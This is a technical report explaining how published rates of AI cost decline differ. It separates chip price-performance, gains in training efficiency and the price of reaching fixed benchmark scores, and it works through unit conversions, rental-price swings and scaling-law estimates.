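# Separating hardware, algorithmic and fixed-capability cost declines in AI trend estimates

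## What an AI cost figure can measure

The cost of artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that developers spend to build models and that customers pay to use them. Both tend to fall for a given level of performance, and researchers publish annual rates of decline. Forecasters use these rates to estimate when smaller firms, universities or criminals will be able to afford a capability that only a few rich companies can afford now. The rates also matter for laws that apply above a set amount of computing power, because the computing power needed for a given capability falls while the legal threshold stays the same.

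Published rates differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, or roughly 1.5×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard fell by close to 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of AI ability falls 13× a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price a company posts for one particular model fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

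A rate of 13× a year means the same thing costs a thirteenth as much after twelve months. These estimates can all be right because the researchers held different things constant. Epoch AI priced an arithmetic operation. Ho and colleagues kept a model's accuracy at predicting text constant, Roodman and Bye kept a test score constant, and Zhu followed the same model from month to month.

### Terms and units

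A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs a great deal of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The developer pays for a training run once. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and it costs money every time someone asks a question.

Both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying and adding, and are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Ho and colleagues put the largest training runs at the time of their paper at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP is an amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The abbreviations for the two look nearly identical and are often confused.

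Models process text in tokens, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* defines as small chunks, usually a few letters or a short word. Sellers quote prices per million tokens and charge a higher rate for the text a model produces than for the text a customer sends. Reasoning models also produce long intermediate working before they answer, and customers pay for those "thinking" tokens too.

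A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. The price of "a given capability" nearly always means the price of reaching a given benchmark score. This definition is convenient, but Roodman and Bye concede that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

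Cost is what a seller spends to supply something, and price is what the buyer pays. The two are easily confused because AI passes through a chain of sellers. Nvidia's price for a chip is a cost to the data centre's owner, whose rental price is a cost to the AI developer, whose price per token is a cost to the customer. A claim that "the cost of AI fell" therefore needs to specify whose cost. Posted prices can also differ from what buyers pay, because large customers negotiate discounts and sellers charge less for repeated text or for work that can wait. Zhu's data contain only list prices, so if discounts grew over the period, buyers' actual prices fell faster than the index.

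### The price of a task

One line of arithmetic connects most of these quantities:

> price per task = tokens per task × compute per token × dollars per unit of compute × price-to-cost ratio

Multiplying tokens per task by FLOP per token gives FLOP per task, and multiplying that by dollars per FLOP gives the seller's computing cost for the task. Multiplying this cost by the price-to-cost ratio gives what the customer pays. The ratio reflects everything other than computing, including salaries, research, profit and any subsidy, which can bring it below one.

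Because the terms multiply, modest improvements in each can produce a large one overall. Suppose a new model needs half as many tokens to solve a problem and a third of the compute per token, and runs on chips that deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. If the price-to-cost ratio stays the same, the task becomes 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 times cheaper.

Epoch AI's chip figure tracks only one term of this identity, dollars per unit of compute, and it measures compute by the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Zhu's 7% tracks the price per token, which is the product of the three terms after tokens per task, for one model at a time. A given model needs roughly the same arithmetic per token over time, so its price can fall only if the seller finds cheaper computing, runs the model more efficiently or accepts a thinner margin. Instead of passing on such savings, sellers mostly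 left old prices alone and released new models that offered more capability at a similar price, which an index of unchanged models does not capture. Roodman and Bye's 13× tracks the left-hand side. At each date they looked for the cheapest way to reach the score with any model, so every term could change.

Tokens per task is the term buyers are most likely to forget. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and compared their actual costs with their listed prices. In 21.8% of the pairings, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, yet its total cost across the tasks was 22% higher. Since cost is the price per token times the number of tokens, Gemini must have used roughly 1.22 ÷ 0.22, or five and a half times, as many tokens. This is approximate because input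 and output tokens have different prices. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversals to large differences in the number of thinking tokens that models use.

The same term explains why spending can rise while prices fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year. It illustrates the fast end with a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. But users who want the best available result keep moving to higher capabilities. In the data behind *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose over time because larger models and longer reasoning used up the savings. One breakthrough result on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, reportedly cost $3,000 to run. The rate of decline at a fixed score is therefore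 a poor guide to a user's total AI spending.

Dollars per unit of compute hides a complication of its own. A chip costs its owner the same whether it works or sits idle, so the relevant figure is the cost of the computing that actually gets done:

> dollars per unit of compute used = dollars per unit of peak compute ÷ share of peak that the work uses

If a seller runs its chips at a quarter of their peak, each useful operation costs four times what the specification sheet implies. If better software raises that share to a half, the cost per useful operation halves without new hardware, and a chip price series does not change. Such gains seem sizeable. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the chips sold grew 4.6× in their total capacity for running AI agents, but only 2.6× in raw 8-bit arithmetic. The ratio, about 1.8, is the growth in useful output per unit of peak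 arithmetic. Both figures describe total capacity, not capacity per dollar, but the gap between them suggests that peak operations are an unreliable measure of answers delivered.

### The cost of training a model

Training has a shorter identity:

> training cost at a fixed capability = training compute needed × dollars per unit of compute

Ho and colleagues' figure measures the compute needed for training, and Epoch AI's chip figure measures dollars. Roodman and Bye's 13× and Zhu's 7% both describe what customers pay to use an already trained model, so neither measures the cost of training.

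A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This follows from the rule that training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, which Ho and colleagues also use. By Epoch AI's count, a dollar spent on chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, where one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as sixteen bit-operations. That is roughly 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar over a four-year working life. The training run therefore uses about $550,000 worth of chips at peak speed, or about $1.4 million at 40% of peak speed. These figures exclude electricity, buildings, networking, staff and the experiments that preceded the final run.

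Over one year at the published rates, the compute needed drops by 2.7× and the chips improve by 1.5×, so the cost falls by about 4×, from $1.4 million to around $340,000. The two rates can be multiplied because they apply to separate terms. The result is only an illustration, since Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, the year Epoch AI's series begins.

Training and inference both depend on the price of computing, but they share only some efficiency gains. A technique that lets a smaller model reach the same accuracy reduces the compute needed for training and for every token the model later produces. A technique that lets a model of the same size learn from less text lowers only the training cost. Ho and colleagues' rate combines the two kinds of gain, which is one reason not to substitute it for compute per token in the price-per-task identity.

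### Converting between rates

The sources publish their rates in at least four forms. To make them comparable, this report converts them to an annual factor, the number of times cheaper (or more efficient) something becomes in a year.

Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall over a year. Each quarter leaves 53% of the previous price, so 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, of the original price remains after four quarters.

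A halving time of T months corresponds to an annual factor of 2^(12/T). Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months gives about 2.7×. Their 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months converts to 1.8× to 6.3×, with the longer halving time giving the lower factor.

Some sources give only the total decline over a period that isn't a whole number of years. PYMNTS, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. That is a factor of about 286 in 23 months, or roughly 19× a year (286 to the power 12/23). Dividing 286 by two years would give 143× a year, which is far too high.

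Economists prefer log points. A change of one log point is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm of the price, so a fall of x log points leaves e⁻ˣ of the original price. Small changes in log points are almost the same as percentages, so a fall of 0.07 log points is about 7%, but larger changes differ. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026) reported a fall of 0.73 log points a year once its index accounted for quality, or 52%, since e⁻⁰·⁷³ is 0.48. (Zhu's November revision lowered the main estimate to 0.51, or 40%.) The advantage of log points is that they can be added, whereas annual factors have to be multiplied. In the training example, 0.40 for chips plus 0.99 for training compute makes 1.39, and e¹·³⁹ is the same factor of 4.

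| Published rate | Annual factor | Fall over a year | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 49% more chip performance per dollar a year | 1.49× | 33% | 0.40 |
| Ho and colleagues: training compute halves every 8.4 months | 2.7× | 63% | 0.99 |
| Roodman and Bye: price of a fixed score falls 47% a quarter | 13× | 92% | 2.54 |
| Zhu: same model's posted price falls 0.07 log points a year | 1.07× | 7% | 0.07 |
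| Zhu: price per token at constant quality falls 0.51 log points a year | 1.67× | 40% | 0.51 |

The most common mistake is to confuse a gain in performance per dollar with a fall in price. If performance per dollar rises 30% a year, it grows by a factor of 1.30, and the same work costs 1 ÷ 1.30 = 0.77 of what it did, a fall of 23%. If the price falls 30% a year, the same work costs 0.70 of what it did, and performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43. Over five years, these rates compound to 3.7× and 5.9×. The error grows with the rate. Epoch AI's 49% annual gain in performance per dollar is equivalent to a 33% fall in the price of computing. Misreading it as a 49% fall gives 1.96× a year instead of 1.49×, and after four years computing would appear to be about 15 times cheaper instead of 5.

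## Measuring how fast AI chips get cheaper

Analysts can measure the cost of chips more directly than any other part of AI's cost, because manufacturers publish chip speeds and buyers' prices are at least roughly known. Estimates of how fast chips get cheaper still differ. Epoch AI's estimate of the annual gain in performance per dollar rose from 30% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Over the winter of 2025–26, the rental price of a widely used AI chip rose by more than a third.

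### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI starts from its own estimates of how many units of each AI chip buyers purchased in each quarter. It adds up the computing power of all those chips and divides the sum by what the buyers spent:

> performance per dollar in a quarter = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Total processing performance (TPP), which US export controls on chips also use, is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists Nvidia's H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second in both cases. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought around 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations a second.

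The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. In constant 2025 dollars, the average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end. A trend line fitted to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly figures gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment the rate is 45%, because converting to 2025 dollars raises the prices of older chips more than those of newer ones.

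The 49% comes from fitting a line through every quarter. Using only the first and last figures gives a 2.5× rise over two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The first quarter was slightly better than the three after it, and the last barely improved on the one before, so the end points understate how steeply the series climbed in between. The confidence interval covers this scatter, but not the effect of choosing other prices or another measure of speed.

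### Most of the gain came from one generation

Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. The change came when buyers moved from the H100 and the similar H200 to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The figures below are derived from Epoch AI's quarterly data and scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price has a performance per dollar of 1.

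| Quarter | Share of spending on H100/H200 | Share of spending on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Individual chips barely got cheaper. The H100's figure rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the whole period, about 8% a year, because of inflation and Epoch AI's assumption that its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000. Zhu found a similar pattern for language models, where the price of an existing model hardly changes and buyers gain by switching to a new one. But the similarity is partly a result of Epoch AI's method, which uses one fixed price for each chip except the H100 and H200 and so would miss discounts on older stock.

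Trade policy also affected the average. The H20, a slower chip Nvidia made for China, had less than a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, but sales had stopped by the last quarter. The average rose 45% between these two quarters, but would have risen about 33% without the H20.

The data cover little more than one change of generation, so neither 6% nor a doubling is a sensible rate to extrapolate. A longer comparison supports a rate near the middle. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective. Over about nine years, that is also an improvement of close to 49% a year.

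### What each choice does to the number

Epoch AI measures the average computing power buyers got per dollar, which is well below the best available. Google's TPU v6e offered 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations a second per dollar, about two and a half times the average at the end of 2025. An index of the best chip on the market would have jumped when the TPU v6e arrived in late 2024 and then stayed almost flat for five quarters, while the average more than doubled. The average is better for estimating how much computing power the industry gets for its money. The best-chip index shows how far the technology has advanced, but it is useful to a buyer only if they can obtain the chip.

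Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so there was no sale price to record. Epoch AI instead estimated what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, and few buyers could get Google's chips at that price. Nvidia's prices include its own large margin, so the comparison favours Google and Amazon, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The effect on the average is modest because Nvidia received most of the spending. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the last quarter's figure by about 6%. The full effect is somewhat larger, because older Google chips are in a mixed category that the published table does not break down. Google has recently begun selling chips to outside customers, and if Epoch AI records those sales at market prices, the same chips will appear to get more expensive.

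All of these are purchase prices for the chip alone, excluding the server around it, the electricity and the building. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which draws on Epoch AI's data, also leaves out running costs. Leaving out a cost changes the growth rate only if that cost grows faster or slower than the price of the chip. If servers and cooling make up a growing share of data centre costs, a chip-only series overstates how fast computing gets cheaper.

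A more important difference is that Our World in Data's series counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while modern AI work mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, for which manufacturers have built special circuits. Across the chips that Epoch AI examined in 2023, these circuits ran 16-bit arithmetic about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. On the H100, the ratios were 15 and 30. A 32-bit series therefore misses much of the progress chip designers have made for AI in the past decade.

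TPP includes the special circuits, but it multiplies the operation rate by the number of bits, which cancels the gain from using smaller numbers. A developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones gets twice as many operations from the same H100, while the chip's TPP stays the same. Someone splitting a price decline into causes can count that doubling as hardware or as algorithmic progress, but counting it as both or neither would be a mistake.

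Chips also run below their peak speed in practice. Epoch AI's 2023 study cites a range of 20% to 70% of peak for training AI models. A constant shortfall would raise the cost of every operation without changing the annual rate of decline. But if the share of peak that developers reach changes from one chip generation to the next, estimates based on peak speed also get the rate wrong. There is good evidence that this share has changed for inference.

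### The earlier figure of 30%

The older number comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, which Epoch AI published. The 30% is a gain in performance per dollar, as the title indicates, and Epoch AI also wrote in the announcement of its hardware database that leading chips had become "30% more cost-effective with each passing year". The annual factor is therefore 1.30×, not the 1.43× that a 30% fall in price would give. The difference affects estimates such as the one in *The Price of Progress*, which divides a price decline by Rahman's figure to isolate algorithmic progress.

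The method changed between the 1.30× and 1.49× estimates, so the increase does not show that chip progress sped up. For the earlier estimate, Epoch AI compared leading Nvidia chips at their release dates, regardless of which chips buyers later purchased. It divided the price of a complete eight-chip server by eight, so each chip's price included a share of the cost of the server and the links between chips. It also adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, whereas the 2026 estimate uses consumer prices.

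The choice of chips alone can change the estimated rate. In an older study of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the top GPU at each date but every 2.07 years for the GPUs AI researchers typically used.

| Epoch AI estimate | Chips counted | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
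| GPU price study | Top GPUs at each date | 2.95 years | 1.26× |
| GPU price study | GPUs typical of AI research | 2.07 years | 1.40× |
| 2023 hardware study | AI chips, 32-bit arithmetic | 2.1 years | 1.39× |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading chips, with servers | 2.6 years | 1.30× |
| 2026 estimate | Average of chips bought | 1.7 years | 1.49× |

The 2023 study's interval for the doubling time, 1.6 to 2.91 years, corresponds to growth of 1.27× to 1.54× a year. Rahman's figure and the 2026 figure both fall within that range. Peak performance per purchase dollar has grown by roughly 1.3× to 1.5× a year, and the data are too noisy to show whether the rate has changed.

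### Why peak speed misleads for inference

To produce each token, a chip running a language model must first read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters, stored as one byte each, and needs all of them for every token. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it can read the whole model 66 times a second and give a single user at most 66 tokens a second. At that rate, the arithmetic takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 6.6 trillion a second, which is a third of one percent of the chip's 8-bit peak. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would serve this user no faster.

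Sellers avoid this by serving many users at once, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. In the example, keeping the arithmetic circuits busy would take about 300 simultaneous users. But each conversation also needs its own memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far so that the chip doesn't have to process that text again for each new token. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the parameters take up 50, so 300 users would have to share the remaining 30. A long conversation can need several gigabytes by itself.

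AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, make the problem worse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes serving them as a problem for the whole system. Agents repeatedly return to the same earlier text, so a seller has to send each request to the machine that already holds the relevant cache, or quickly move the cache to the machine handling the request. Long sessions overflow the chip's fast memory into slower kinds. Models too large for one chip add more traffic, because the chips have to exchange partial results over the links between them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the amount of arithmetic agents need for each byte read from memory varies substantially between uses.

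Until recently, the memory bandwidth of AI chips (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) grew more slowly than their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found in 2023 that arithmetic speed had doubled every 2.3 years since 2010, while memory bandwidth had doubled about every 4 years. On those trends, bandwidth per operation falls by about 12% a year, and peak speed increasingly overstates how many tokens a chip can produce.

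Direct measurement avoids some of these difficulties, but it does not produce a single cost per token for each chip. SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceMax, tests combinations of chip and software every night and estimates the cost per million tokens. According to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, a chip that serves many users at once produces cheaper tokens, but each user waits longer for an answer. Its cost per token therefore depends on how long the seller thinks customers will wait. Software changes can also alter the cost on a given chip from one month to the next, even though the chip's specifications stay the same.

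Li, at Epoch AI, has tried to combine the missing factors in a single measure, the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes as going "beyond FLOP/s with memory and inter-chip communication". Based on this index, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit compute.

Both figures describe total capacity from the same purchases, so the growth in spending cancels out of their ratio, and the ratio of 1.8 also applies per dollar. If arithmetic per dollar improved at Epoch AI's average of 1.49×, inference capacity per dollar improved by about 2.6×. This estimate is rough because it combines a three-year average with one year's change, but it runs opposite to the older trend in memory. The new systems gained more in memory and communication than in arithmetic, and peak speed understated how fast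 inference got cheaper that year.

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, supports this. It replays the recorded work of real coding agents and measures how many a system can serve at once per megawatt of power without any running too slowly. According to Forkast, a system of 72 linked GB300 chips served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the H200. In Epoch AI's chip series, the GB300's peak performance per dollar is only 2.3 times the H200's. Part of this gap comes from comparing agents per megawatt with operations per dollar. Tuning can also affect the results. An AMD system served only 3,551 agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis set it up without a submission from AMD, and the result may improve with AMD's help.

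### Rental prices

Many users of AI chips rent them by the hour from cloud companies, and rents depend on supply and demand as well as technology. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, even though the chips were now a generation old.

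SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation. Supply tightened at the same time. Prices of ordinary computer memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some cloud companies delayed new data centres as a result. Epoch AI's chip series could not have captured these changes, since it ends in 2025 and covers the price of the chip without the server.

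The longer trends fit this account. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens at current prices is growing roughly 10× a year, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. More efficient models close some of the gap by using less computing per token. If a gap remains, buyers bid up the price of existing chips.

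A short identity shows how computing can get dearer while chips improve:

> rent per unit of compute = purchase price per unit of compute × rent per dollar of purchase price

An H100 that is never idle earns about $14,900 a year at $1.70 an hour, or 57% of a $26,000 purchase price. At $2.35 an hour it earns $20,600, or 79%. This ratio, the second term of the identity, therefore rose by 38% in five months. Improvement at 49% a year would have cut the first term by about 15% over the same period. If rents on newer chips rose as much as those on the H100, a customer who always rented the latest hardware would have paid around 17% more per unit of compute at the end than at the start.

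Rents seem to have stayed high. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53, well above the $2.74 for actual transactions. The source and method differ from SemiAnalysis' survey, so the step from $2.35 to $2.74 is only a rough sign of a further increase. Advertised rates can also mislead, because most rentals happen under privately negotiated contracts and posted prices often change only after the contract market has moved, according to SemiAnalysis. Late in November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rents of two Blackwell chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour. Implied rents are another different measure, so comparing these figures with a one-year H100 contract would mix a change of chip with a change of method.

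Swings like these matter most over short periods. Chips improving at 49% a year take about ten months to offset a 38% rise in rents, so such a rise has little effect on a five-year forecast but does affect an estimate of what a renter can afford next spring.

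## Estimating training efficiency from loss and scaling laws

The compute needed to train a model to a given standard is harder to measure than the price of chips. The amount developers save each year is not listed on any specification sheet, so researchers infer it by comparing models of different ages and sizes. Most early estimates for language models hold constant the prediction loss, the quantity that training reduces.

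### Loss and scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) shows how these probabilities become a loss. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss for the text is the average over all positions. A model that gave 50% to one such token and 10% to another has losses of 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this average loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

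A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers train larger models on more text. Ho and colleagues began with one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

> loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so if developers increase N and D in a sensible proportion, the law can be approximated with compute, C, alone:

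> loss = E + A ÷ C^k

The exponent k is small, so returns to compute diminish quickly. If k were 0.1, halving the gap between the loss and the floor would take about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much compute.

### Turning a release date into compute

A scaling law describes models that developers build with the same methods. If newer models have a lower loss than older ones that used the same compute, the methods have improved, and researchers can express the improvement as compute. They replace C in the formula with effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If efficiency grows at a constant rate g, taking logarithms gives an equation that a standard regression can fit:

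> ln(loss − E) = constant − k × ln C − k × g × years since the reference date

The regression produces a slope for compute, k, and a slope for the date, k × g. Dividing the date slope by the compute slope gives g, in log points a year. If both slopes were 0.1, g would be 1, and developers would need e¹ (about 2.7) times less compute each year.

Dividing by the compute slope makes the method fragile, because loss responds so weakly to compute that the slope is small, and a small error in it changes the answer a lot. If the true compute slope were 0.08, the same date slope would give 3.5× a year, and if it were 0.12, only 2.3×. Estimating the compute slope precisely requires models of very different sizes from the same period. But developers have tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets together, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two effects hard to separate in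 their data.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of training efficiency without using a scaling law. They rebuilt 15 popular image recognition models and measured how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which is a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7× a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the estimate depends on the chosen performance target. If the target is easy, early programs could reach it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. Better methods seem to explain all of the progress when the target is so hard that early programs might never have reached it with any amount of compute. They calculated that changing the target could change Hernandez and Brown's estimated rate by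 about a factor of ten.

They instead fitted one formula to many programs at every level of accuracy, with terms for compute, number of training images and date. The date slope was 0.159 and the compute slope 0.154, so a year of progress had the same effect as raising log compute by 1.03, or using 2.8× as much compute. That is close to their published estimate that the compute requirement halves every nine months (2.5× a year). The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× a year. They found no clear sign that programs had become better at using each image.

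### Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, all scored on at least one of three standard texts: two sets of Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank. Only 231 models had a known loss, date, parameter count and training set size. For the main analysis, they used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

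Ho and colleagues compared around 90 ways to write the formula. They tested each by fitting it to all the models except one, predicting the loss of the missing model, and repeating this for every model. The version they chose has separate constants for each test text but the same exponents and rate of progress for all of them. They left out a floor because their data were too noisy to estimate one and including it barely changed the result. The chosen version's predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

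This version uses separate rates of improvement for parameters and data. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so the rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8). The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, which gives the rate of 2.7× a year. Pooling the ten formulas that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but widened the 95% confidence interval from 4.5–14.3 months to 1.5–17.6. Relying on one formula therefore understates the uncertainty. After adding newer data, Epoch AI now gives the interval as 1.5× to 64× a year.

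Ho and colleagues' best-known estimate is that better methods between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as using 22,000 times as much compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and they say that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain even half that size. It is also very sensitive to the doubling time, since doubling every 8.4 months compounds to about 7,400× over nine years, while doubling every 7.5 months gives about 22,000×.

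The formula also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, pointed out that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the most skilled developers also train the largest models, some of the benefit of their skill looks like a benefit of compute, which inflates the compute slope and makes progress look slower than it was. If large models tend to be less efficient, the bias goes the other way. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated, and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

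### Gains that grow with scale

Regressions can show that efficiency improved but not which inventions improved it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000× gain experimentally. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than 2×. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, the components accounted for a 7.9× gain. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7×, so the components' gains partly overlap.

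Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying model size. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at an easy loss target, 29× at a harder one and about 77× at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives an advantage of 352×. A better split of compute between parameters and text added another 3.7×, and this gain also grows with scale. On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360× gain that they could reconstruct.

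Epoch AI's essay gives the Transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs as 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the advantage doubles with roughly every fivefold increase in compute. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1× a year. At these rates, the measured efficiency of Transformers over LSTMs would rise about 1.8× a year even if nobody invented anything after 2017. Under the same assumption, a researcher who used the Transformer as the reference would find no progress over those years.

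The saving is still real for a company training at the frontier, since an LSTM of equal quality would cost it hundreds of times more, but it is much smaller for a developer with a small budget. Ho and colleagues had warned in 2024 that their result did not show that tiny models using every modern technique could match much larger ones. They also tested formulas whose exponents changed over time, and these predicted almost as well as the one they chose. Their data cannot distinguish steady invention from a few inventions that help more as budgets grow.

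The experiments are also limited by their small scale. They used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10²³ FLOP. They found that the smaller post-2017 changes helped about equally at every size they tried, but a technique that helps only models with billions of parameters would look useless in such a test. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

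### How much of the gain is better data

Epoch AI's essay offers better training data as a second explanation for rapid progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year, the rate the essay considers most likely for all stages of training together, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks data accounts for much of the difference in efficiency, because developers replaced raw web pages with text that they had heavily filtered or generated with other models.

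In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss on a fixed text would favor models trained on similar text. Over the six years, better data was worth 12× in compute and better model designs 3.7×. That is about 1.5× and 1.24× a year, or 1.9× a year combined.

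Patel and Han doubt that the same split holds for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything and may do worse if developers filter too strictly. They also argue that new designs mainly made it possible to do very large training runs without breakdowns. A measure of compute saved at a fixed, small budget does not capture this benefit.

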